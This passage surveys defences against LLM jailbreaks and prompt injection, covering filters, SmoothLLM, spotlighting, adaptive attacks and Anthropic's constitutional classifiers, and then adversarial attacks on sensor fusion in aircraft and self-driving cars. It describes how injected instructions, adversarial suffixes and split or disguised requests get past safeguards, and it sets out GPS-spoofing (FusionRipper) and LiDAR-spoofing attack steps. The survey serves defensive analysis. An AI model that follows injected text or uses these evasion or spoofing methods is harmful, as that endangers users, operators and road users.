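The filter caught at least 99% of the attacked prompts on each of five models. But a version that checked ten tokens at a time also flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to reject, so they suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence. When they set the optimiser to keep perplexity low as well as produce a jailbreak, it often failed to do both. Ten-token suffixes, the best length they tried, produced a jailbreak 52% of the time and got past the ten-token filter 32% of the time. The filter does not stop jailbreaks written in fluent sentences, because their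 perplexity is already low.

Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the model received it. The table shows how often the model complied with a forbidden request.

| Model | With the suffix | With the suffix, paraphrased | Without the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the adversarial suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little to protect Alpaca, which complied with almost any request anyway. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by about 10–15%, perhaps partly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes answered a prompt instead of rewriting it. A paraphraser can also be attacked, because it is itself a language model. With full knowledge of a different paraphraser, the team found a prompt that made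 it return the adversarial tokens unchanged.

A milder kind of rewriting splits tokens into smaller ones, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". This lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success rate of forbidden requests without the attack suffix from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to refuse such requests only in their normal form. Splitting tokens can therefore weaken a protection that the vendor has built in.

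### Random typing errors and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing to text. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the model. A separate program checks whether each response is a jailbreak, and the system returns one that matches the majority verdict.

The suffix attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies and enough random changes, both rates fell below 1%. Using two copies, which takes one more query than usual, reduced them to 13.9% and 3.1%. The defence was weaker against PAIR, in which a second language model writes persuasive requests in ordinary language. It only halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4, probably because a persuasive request remains persuasive after a few characters change.

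SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, but a much weaker one than Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images. It assumes that a suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Let α be the probability that a random copy has that many changes in the suffix. The defence then succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For ten copies and α = 0.8, the probability is about 99.4%. The formula says nothing about attacks that survive typing errors. Robey and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, which was no stronger than the ordinary one. They optimised it against a substitute for the defence, though, so a more direct attack might do better.

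Using 20 copies of each prompt, with 5% of the characters changed, lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, from 76.7% to 70.3%. It also multiplies the number of queries by 20. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the loss of quality by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. Implemented as described, this would return the answer the attacker wanted in exactly the cases where the random changes had disabled the suffix, so an operator should test the variant before using it.

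### Marking text as untrusted

Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, addressed prompt injection. Their method, spotlighting, changes the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and adds an instruction not to obey anything written in that form. They tried three versions:

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a special character between the words, as in "please^find^attached".
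- Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which capable models can decode.

Tests of the method used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to ignore the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded more than half the time. A warning in the prompt hardly helped. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the documents, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

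Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5's performance on four standard language tasks. Encoding reduced it greatly because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most tasks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against delimiters, since an attacker who learns the symbols can include them in the text. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for every request. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible markers.

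A keyword attack is easy to score but not very realistic. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely. An attacker trying to steal data would presumably want the assistant to write a normal summary while also forwarding the user's messages.

Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. A possible explanation comes from a similar defence at Google, which inserted a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instructions, and would probably work less well in some languages. If datamarking works the same way, it is more like Jain and colleagues' token splitting than a label identifying who wrote the text.

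Separating instructions from documents more reliably would need a different kind of model. Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as the conversation. Some callers imitated the tones to make free calls, until telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Current language models receive instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, and an operator cannot add a second channel from outside the model.

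### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Most of these early tests used fixed attacks or attacks designed without the defence in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did for language models what Athalye and colleagues had done for image classifiers. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with automated attacks and an online competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, whereas the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

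Nine of the 12 leave the main model unchanged, so the insurance company could consider them:

| Defence | What it does | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds specially optimised wording to the prompt | 98% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify inputs as safe or unsafe | Over 90% each |
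| PIGuard | Classifies inputs as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions with and without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks from a standard test of AI agents had succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. An operator who relied on that figure would have badly underestimated the risk. The percentages in the table can't be used to tell which defence is best, because the tests used different tasks.

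The other three defences retrained the model, and they did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, up from the 2% its developers had reported. An operator who cannot retrain a model is therefore not losing a reliable fix, at least among the methods tested.

Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attack on the classifiers ample computing power and access to each classifier's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. The study therefore shows that the defences can be broken, but not how much work a typical criminal would need. Jain and colleagues had argued that a defence is useful if it makes attacks require much more computing. Nasr and colleagues reply that a few days of computing on ordinary graphics processors is too low a barrier to count as security. That seems right for a company that holds valuable data, particularly since the human participants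 had limited feedback and still defeated every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

Many successful injections contained nothing obviously hostile, so a classifier could catch them only by flagging many more harmless texts. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having because they are easy to add and stop some simple attacks.

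### Classifiers trained from written rules

The best evidence for screening comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its classifiers have a narrower purpose than the ones in the table. They are meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which are single strategies that extract detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate training examples from them. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model produces it.

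Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for each successful report. The company estimates that the roughly 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

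Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for harmless questions about chemistry. This version blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, not this one.

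On a sample of prompts from the human testers, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. This comparison is the most relevant result for a company that can process only inputs. Most of the reduction came from the input classifier, although these testers had been attacking both classifiers at once.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that bug bounty participants had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

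### A cheaper system that also checks the answer

Further testing showed that attackers could get past separate checks of the prompt and the answer by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, their final system screens everything with a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model has already calculated. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier.

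In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
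| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with the probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system refused about one request in 2,000 during a month of trials on real traffic. Testers attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The reduction in cost is large and convincing, but the improvement in security over the earlier system is less certain. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If each attempt had the same small chance of success, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

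Hours of testing are also a limited measure because the results depend on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers and no probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions, but the figures in the table come from Anthropic's own programme and measurements.

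Even a successful jailbreak may make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one kind of disguise and 32.3% with another. An attacker who lacks the expertise to spot the errors would get less reliable help, though a better disguise might preserve more of the model's ability.

The insurance company could not build the final system itself, because the probe needs access to the model's internal calculations. It could train an exchange classifier, which needs only the text of the prompt and the answer, but it would have to pay for a second model to check every exchange. It would also have to connect the classifier correctly. In Anthropic's first test, a programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

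Anthropic's results probably don't carry over to prompt injection. A classifier can learn to recognise instructions for making a chemical weapon, whoever asks for them. But an email asking the insurer to change the bank account for a claim may be worded identically whether it comes from the customer or a thief, so the insurer would have to check with the customer through contact details it already holds.

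## Combining sensors by vote or by weight: an airliner and a car's position estimate

Engineers fit an aircraft or a car with several sensors to check one measurement against another, much as an insurer checks a suspicious email by phoning the customer. The comparison helps only if enough of the sensors are right.

### What a vote guarantees

Suppose three sensors measure the same angle and report 4.0, 4.1 and 19 degrees. The average is about 9, and an attacker who controlled one sensor could push it as far as they liked. The median, or middle reading, is 4.1. That is a good answer if the third sensor is faulty, but it is about 15 degrees too low if the angle really is 19 and the first two sensors are wrong. The three readings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these readings can be right in both.

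With 2f + 1 sensors, the median stays within the range of the correct readings if at most f sensors are wrong. The median and the f readings above it total f + 1, so at least one of them is correct, and the median cannot be higher than that one. By the same argument, the median cannot be lower than the lowest correct reading.

Real sensors are never exact, so *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of the n sensors are wrong, the method returns the range from the lowest to the highest value that lies in at least n − f intervals. For the intervals 3.5–4.5, 3.6–4.6 and 18.5–19.5, with f = 1, the result is 3.6–4.5. The result must contain the true value, because at least n − f of the intervals do.

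The number of sensors needed depends on how they fail. If a failed sensor can always be detected, for example because it goes silent, a system can lose all but one and still work. If a faulty sensor can report an interval that is much too wide, three sensors may be too few to keep the result precise. When two correct sensors report 3–4 and 4–5 and a faulty one reports 0–10, the result is 3–5, twice as wide as either correct interval. Marzullo proved that the result is never wider than the widest correct interval if there are more than 3f sensors, where f is the number of faulty ones. This guarantee requires at least four sensors when one is faulty.

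His method also marks a sensor as faulty if its interval does not overlap the result. In the first example, it discards the reading of 19, even if that sensor is the only one working.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied sensors that measure different quantities in a system that changes over time according to known linear equations. The attacker controls q of the p sensors and can make them report anything. To be sure of recovering the true state, the receiver needs any two different states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Otherwise the attacker can make half of the sensors that differ match the wrong state, and the receiver cannot tell which half is false. So no system can always correct attacks on half or more of its sensors. They also proved that almost all systems can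 correct attacks on any smaller number.

Here, "almost all" excludes special cases that would practically never occur if someone chose the equations at random. Engineers don't choose sensors at random, so a real system can be one of these cases. For example, suppose a vehicle has two position sensors and a speedometer. If it were 10 metres further along the road at the same speed, only the position sensors' readings would change. By the condition above, the vehicle cannot correct even one false position sensor, although it has three sensors in total.

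### Sensors that fail together

These guarantees hold only while the number of wrong sensors stays within the limit, and Marzullo tells designers to build sensors that fail independently. If two sensors each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But if a shared cause that disables both, such as ice, accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, they fail together about 8% of the time, with separate causes adding only about 0.04 points.

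The shared cause also weakens a vote among three such sensors. If the sensors failed independently, at least two would fail at once 2.8% of the time. With the shared cause, the figure is about 8.1%, hardly better than the 10% for one sensor. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring it below 8%. Any shared weakness can have this effect, including an object built to deceive a camera and a laser scanner together. The same concern applies to votes among models trained on separate data.

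The vote still works with two faulty sensors if one reads too high and the other too low, because the correct reading is in the middle. It fails when both are wrong in the same direction, which tends to happen when the errors have a shared cause or come from a single attacker.

Sensors that use different physical principles are less likely to fail from a shared cause. Marzullo gives the example of working out a gas's temperature from a pressure gauge, which may be unharmed by whatever breaks a thermometer.

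### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 flown by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. No machine learning was involved. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA), states that the crew was checking the plane's systems at the end of a lease, before its return to Air New Zealand.

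One of the checks concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the plane meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift. In normal operation, the A320's computers use measurements from three sensors to keep the angle within limits.

Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted plane without covering these sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the cruise, as the BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) explain in *Hands across the sea*. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to an online review by Albright that quotes the official accident report at length. Both angles were normal for cruising, so the working sensor presumably agreed with them at first. The monitoring system did not warn the crew.

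About 40 minutes later, at about 3,000 feet, the crew slowed the plane to show that the computers would stop it from stalling. The true angle rose, but the two blocked sensors still read about 4 degrees, and the protections did not act. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were also too low. The speed had fallen to 99 knots when the stall warning sounded. The warning came at close to the correct angle, so the investigators concluded that the third sensor was working.

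David and Sartorius say the two agreeing sensors disabled the protections, but they do not describe how the computers compared the three readings. A vote would explain why the protections were disabled. If the third sensor had reported 19 degrees, for example, the median of 3.8, 4.2 and 19 would have been 4.2. The security firm Pen Test Partners describes such a vote in an incident on another Airbus, an A321 registered D-AIDP. Two of its three sensors stuck, and the computers discarded the one valid reading. The protections then lowered the nose without a command from the pilots, so a faulty majority can also trigger a safety system when it isn't needed.

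The blocked sensors were only one cause of the crash. When the warning sounded, the captain added thrust and lowered the nose, the standard response. But as the plane slowed, an automatic system had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The flight controls then switched to a mode in which that system no longer worked, and nobody used the manual trim wheel. The added thrust raised the nose to 57 degrees, the plane lost nearly all its speed, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

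The investigators also criticised how the flight was organised. The pilots had no training for such checks. Air traffic controllers had refused some of the planned manoeuvres, so the crew improvised the low-speed check during the approach, although Airbus's manual specified an altitude of 14,000 feet. At a higher altitude, the crew would have had more time to recover from the sensor failure. David and Sartorius also cite a lack of regulations for flights without paying passengers.

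One cross-check did detect a problem. The plane estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from its takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. The estimates disagreed, and a display showed "CHECK GW" (gross weight), but the crew did not notice. The second estimate did not use the angle-of-attack sensors, so the ice could not affect it. A fourth angle-of-attack sensor of the same type, rinsed in the same way, might have frozen with the others.

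### How a Kalman filter weights its sensors

A simple vote treats all sensors as equally good. Self-driving cars usually weight them instead, because a sensor's accuracy changes with conditions. For example, a LiDAR (laser scanner) can locate a car to within centimetres by matching its scans to a detailed map, but does worse in rain or fog. A Kalman filter usually sets the weights. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found in *Drift with Devil* that 14 of 18 recent papers on combining sensors to locate vehicles and robots used one.

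The filter keeps an estimate of the car's position and a variance P, which is larger when the filter is less certain. Each new reading has its own variance R. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, by a fraction called the Kalman gain:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

Suppose an attacker shifts a satellite reading 1 metre to the left, and R is 0.25. If the uncertainty in the filter's estimate is low, with P = 0.01, then K is about 0.04 and the estimate moves 4 cm. If the uncertainty is high, with P = 1, then K is 0.8 and the same false reading moves the estimate 80 cm, about 20 times as far.

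Most such filters also reject outliers. A common test rejects a reading if

(reading − old estimate)² / (P + R) > 3.841

With P = 0.01, this excludes any reading more than 1 metre from the estimate, so one false reading can move the estimate by at most about 4 cm. With P = 1, the filter accepts readings up to 2.2 metres away, and one false reading can move the estimate by 1.75 metres. When the estimate is less certain, the filter therefore accepts larger errors and gives them more weight.

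The false reading that moved the estimate 80 cm also lowers the filter's variance from 1 to 0.2, because the filter counts every accepted reading as information. Accurate readings from other sensors therefore pull the estimate back less. If the LiDAR readings are also uncertain, with R = 4, five correct ones remove only about 16 cm of the error, ignoring the uncertainty that the car's own movement adds. If the attacker keeps increasing the error, the correct LiDAR position eventually lies so far from the estimate that the filter rejects it as an outlier.

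### Taking over a car's position estimate

Shen and colleagues found this effect in the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, which provides self-driving taxi services in China. The software receives satellite positions once a second, LiDAR positions five times a second and inertial measurements 200 times a second. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, not position, so the car has only two votes on its position, like the vehicle with the speedometer. Its earlier estimate adds some evidence, but only as long as that estimate is right.

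The attack uses GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits fake satellite signals stronger than the real ones, so the receiver computes a false position. The attacker follows the car and shifts its apparent position sideways. If the false position is too far to the right, the software steers left. On a local road, an error of about 0.9 metres is enough to drive the car off the road, and 2.4 metres is enough to put it in the oncoming lane.

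Shen and colleagues first searched for the largest error an attacker could cause with ten false readings, starting at different moments in a four-minute recording of a real drive. In 76% of cases, the error never reached 0.9 metres. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, it never exceeded 7.6 cm. Combining the sensors therefore usually protected the car. But in 14% of cases in the real recording, the error grew exponentially past 2 metres, and the filter began rejecting the LiDAR. These cases were associated mainly with high uncertainty in the filter's estimate and in the LiDAR readings.

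An attacker in another car cannot see how certain the filter is. FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, finds out by watching how the car moves:

1. Shift the satellite position sideways by a constant distance d, for example 0.7 metres.
2. Once the car has drifted about 0.3 metres, enough to touch a lane line on a local road, multiply the shift by a factor f with every new satellite reading. If f is 1.3, ten readings increase the shift from 0.7 to 9.7 metres.

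They tested the attack on six recordings, one from Apollo and five from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset. Given two minutes and the best settings for each recording, the attack put the car off the road from at least 97% of possible starting moments and on the wrong side of the road from at least 91%. It took about half a minute on average.

The table compares versions of the attack.

| Version of the attack | Recording | Off the road | Wrong side of the road |
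|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps, best settings | Apollo | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant shift only | Apollo | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing shift only | Apollo | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random shifts of up to 10 metres | Apollo | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Both steps, with the car's steering response calculated | Apollo | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Both steps, with three times the expected spoofing error | Apollo | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Both steps, settings chosen on other recordings | KAIST | 84.2% | 80.7% |

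The last row is the best guide to what an attacker could expect. The highest success rates come from trying 180 combinations of d and f on each recording and reporting the best result, and a different combination was best for each of the six recordings. A real attacker would have to choose d and f beforehand. Shen and colleagues suggest that the attacker could practise in taxis of the same model, stopping each attempt before the car's driving looks abnormal. They estimate that this would take an average of 42 trips of 90 seconds each, or at most half a day.

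### What the tests simulated

Shen and colleagues tested the attack by changing the satellite readings in the recordings, because of the cost of using a real self-driving car and the laws on GPS spoofing. Their test assumes that the attacker has already captured the car's receiver, that the false signals appear as precise as genuine ones, and that the attacker can track the car's position to within several centimetres. Other researchers had already spoofed the receivers of real cars, including Teslas, but nobody had shown in a moving car that an attacker could meet all these conditions together.

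The KAIST recordings did not include the map that Apollo's LiDAR software needs, so Shen and colleagues used perfect LiDAR positions with a fixed, typical uncertainty. They argue that this made the attack harder. The attack's high success rate suggests that noise in the satellite and inertial readings alone can make a filter vulnerable.

They also ran the complete Apollo software in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The software's obstacle detection did not prevent either crash, but two scenarios are too few to establish a success rate.

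It is unclear how far the results apply to other companies' cars, because Apollo's was the only commercial-grade software of this kind that Shen and colleagues could obtain. FusionRipper also succeeded every time against two filters designed for general robotics, but those filters were wrong by more than a metre even without an attack, and random shifts put the car off the road more than 95% of the time with them. Its success against them is therefore poor evidence about a filter that is normally accurate to about 5 cm.

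### A third vote on the car's position

The most direct defence is to detect or prevent GPS spoofing. A receiver can check for signals that are unusually strong or arrive from the wrong direction, but Shen and colleagues note that advanced spoofers can get around such checks. Cryptographic signatures on civilian satellite signals would stop an attacker from inventing signals, but not from recording genuine ones and replaying them. In 2020, Shen and colleagues expected such signatures to require major changes to satellites and receivers. More accurate LiDAR positioning would also help, because the filter's estimate would be uncertain less often, but Apollo already used high-end sensors.

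For the short term, they recommend checking the estimate with a camera that detects lane lines. Both versions of the attack push the car out of its lane, which the camera should pick up. Many ordinary cars already had this technology, but the latest version of Apollo used it only to calibrate cameras, and Autoware, another self-driving system, did not use it. This may be because a camera measures the car's position within its lane, while the filter estimates its position on a map. The system would also have to allow for deliberate lane changes and worn markings.

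An alarm alone may not keep the passengers safe. A car that detects that its position estimate is false but has no replacement cannot reliably find the hard shoulder, and may stop in the middle of a motorway lane. To continue safely, it has to identify which source is wrong.

If the car knows which lane it is in, the camera and the map together could provide a third reading of its sideways position. By the 2f + 1 rule, three readings are enough to correct one false source, provided the system compares them directly instead of using a filter that gives the satellite reading most of the weight when the filter's own estimate is uncertain. Shen and colleagues point out that attackers can also deceive lane detection. But to win a vote, they would have to deceive the camera and the satellite receiver at the same time, by similar amounts in the same direction.

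## Camera and LiDAR together in automated driving

Lohn (2020) argued in *Hacking AI* that a car might still stop at a stop sign even if stickers on the sign made its camera software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The car's laser or radar could detect crossing traffic, other cars could be stopping, its software might account for the fact that intersections usually have stop signs, or a rule might forbid it to cross a blind intersection at high speed.

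This is only a thought experiment. Most of the safeguards in it do not correct the misreading. A LiDAR captures little of what is printed on a sign, so it helps only if it can detect something else, such as a lorry coming from the left. If a wall hides the lorry, the car depends on its rules or its knowledge of intersections. Lohn added that attackers can compromise several systems or find a single point of failure. Researchers have since attacked the combination of camera and LiDAR in both ways.

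### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light from each direction, but a single picture does not directly give distances. A LiDAR fires laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, to a surface 30 metres away and back. Pulses in many directions produce a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions on the surfaces around the car.

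Software can combine the two in several ways:

- In early fusion, a neural network extracts numerical features from the image and the point cloud and mixes them before it detects any objects.
- In late fusion, one model finds objects in the image, another finds them in the point cloud, and a set of rules or a further network reconciles the two lists. Baidu Apollo and Autoware use hand-written rules.
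- In sequential fusion, a camera model finds an object first, and a second model then examines only the LiDAR points in that direction.

Developers combine sensors mainly for accuracy, but many researchers have also recommended the practice as a defence. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that this advice assumes at least one source will still be right.

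### One shape that both sensors miss

Cao and colleagues altered the shape of an object to deceive both sensors with a single change. They started with computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in. An optimiser moved points on the surface by up to 2 cm along each axis, calculated how the camera and the LiDAR would capture the new shape, and repeated this until neither the camera model nor the LiDAR model detected the object. The attacker needs full knowledge of both detection models. The finished cone looked slightly worn, and the 105 participants in a survey generally found it no more suspicious than a normal one.

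The team placed the objects in 100 recorded road scenes, usually 7 metres ahead of the car, which is the braking distance at 25 mph. They counted a success only if the camera model and the LiDAR model both missed the object, in which case no rule for reconciling the two models' lists of objects could restore it. Across four combinations of models from Apollo and Autoware, the attack hid the cone and the bench in every scene and the toy car in 91–97% of scenes.

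The assumption that the sensors fail independently was wrong. Both respond to shape, so one object can cause both to fail, as ice did with the airliner's angle-of-attack sensors. But random dents of about the same size hid the cone from both models in only 8% of scenes. An engineer who tested the car with cones damaged by traffic would therefore correctly conclude that accidental damage seldom makes both sensors fail together, but would badly underestimate how often deliberately designed damage could do so.

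There is less physical evidence, partly because the team lost access to their test car. Before losing it, they 3D-printed a cube 75 cm wide and drove a LiDAR past it. The LiDAR model detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. Their only physical test with both sensors used a cone less than a sixth of full size, placed on a paper road. Both models missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected a normal cone at 19.

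They also tested all of Apollo in a driving simulator, with 100 runs for each cone at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone every time and stopped for the normal cone every time. An attacker could make such a collision dangerous by filling the cone with granite. A separate emergency brake might prevent some crashes, but Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

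Of four simple preprocessing transformations, the best was median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours. It reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making normal objects harder to detect. The attacker had not prepared for the smoothing, though, so this result probably overstates the protection.

### False points behind a real car

An attacker with a laser can also make a car detect objects that do not exist. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who cannot affect the camera and knows nothing about the car's models. This attacker adds up to 200 false points to the LiDAR's readings by sending laser pulses into it.

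The first simulated attacks placed false LiDAR points without regard to the camera image. Models that used only LiDAR often reported a car at those points. Three of the four fusion models generally did so less than 5% of the time, because the camera image showed no car there. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Fusion therefore protects a car against a crude LiDAR attack, provided the model is reasonably accurate to begin with.

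A better attack exploits the camera's inability to measure distance. A car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away looks as wide to the camera as an object 3.6 metres wide and 40 metres away. If the attacker places false LiDAR points directly behind a real car, as seen from the victim's car, they match the camera image. In one example, 20 randomly scattered points about 7 metres behind a car caused the fusion model to report the car at the false position, despite 238 genuine points on the car.

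The cross-check failed because it compared directions, while the attacker changed only distances. Several specialised defences against false LiDAR points also failed. One looks for laser pulses that seem to have passed through a solid object. At least 92% of the successful attacks on each model got past it, because the real car in front blocks most of those pulses.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven models, four of which used both sensors. For nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away, some number and placement of false LiDAR points produced a false object. This is a best case for the attacker, because the researchers tried many combinations on each car and a real attacker might get only one attempt. But the attack does not need much precision, since random clusters worked about as well as points copied from the outline of a real car. For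 nearly all the models, the smallest sufficient number of points averaged less than 20.

To affect driving, the false object has to persist over several frames. In a simulated motorway scene, 60 false points in each of five frames, spread over one second, made the car ahead appear to accelerate away. A cruise control system that relied on this estimate would speed up towards that car. In another simulation, Apollo braked hard for an object that did not exist. The researchers had altered recorded sensor data, run Apollo on it, and replayed the resulting commands in the simulator.

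Using real equipment, the researchers placed false points at chosen distances behind a parked car and moved them back and forth. The attacking laser and the victim's LiDAR were both stationary. In traffic, the attacker would have to keep the laser aimed at a moving sensor, which nobody had fully demonstrated at the time.

### A printed sheet on the road

Printing a poster takes less effort than using lasers or large 3D prints. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked only the camera and left the LiDAR data unchanged. They targeted six fusion models that combine camera and LiDAR data before making their final detections. LiDAR usually contributes more than the camera in such models, so one might expect it to correct the camera's mistakes.

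A simplified network shows why it may not. Let a be a feature from the image, b a feature from the point cloud, and c the fused feature:

c = w₁a + w₂b

If the attacker changes a by Δ, the fused feature becomes c + w₁Δ whatever the value of b, so correct LiDAR data does not cancel the error. The calculation also does not check whether a and b agree. Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂, normally on data that nobody has attacked. The assumption of fair weighting failed here because the camera's weight reflects its reliability under normal conditions and stays the same when an attacker controls part of the picture.

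Cheng and colleagues tried two patches, both designed with full knowledge of the model. One was a 2 × 2.5 metre sheet on the road, 7 metres in front of a car waiting at a traffic light, meant to hide everything nearby. The other covered one square metre on the back of a vehicle and was meant to hide only that vehicle.

For the road sheet, the table gives mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false detections. For the patch on a vehicle, it gives the model's confidence that the vehicle is there. The models discard detections with a confidence below 0.3.

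| Model | Precision, no sheet | Precision, sheet on road | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
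| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The patch on the vehicle worked against all six models, but the road sheet worked only against the two BEVFusion models. In these two, a change in one part of the picture could affect the detection of objects elsewhere. The other four were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects themselves. A developer can therefore reduce the danger from road markings by choosing a different fusion network.

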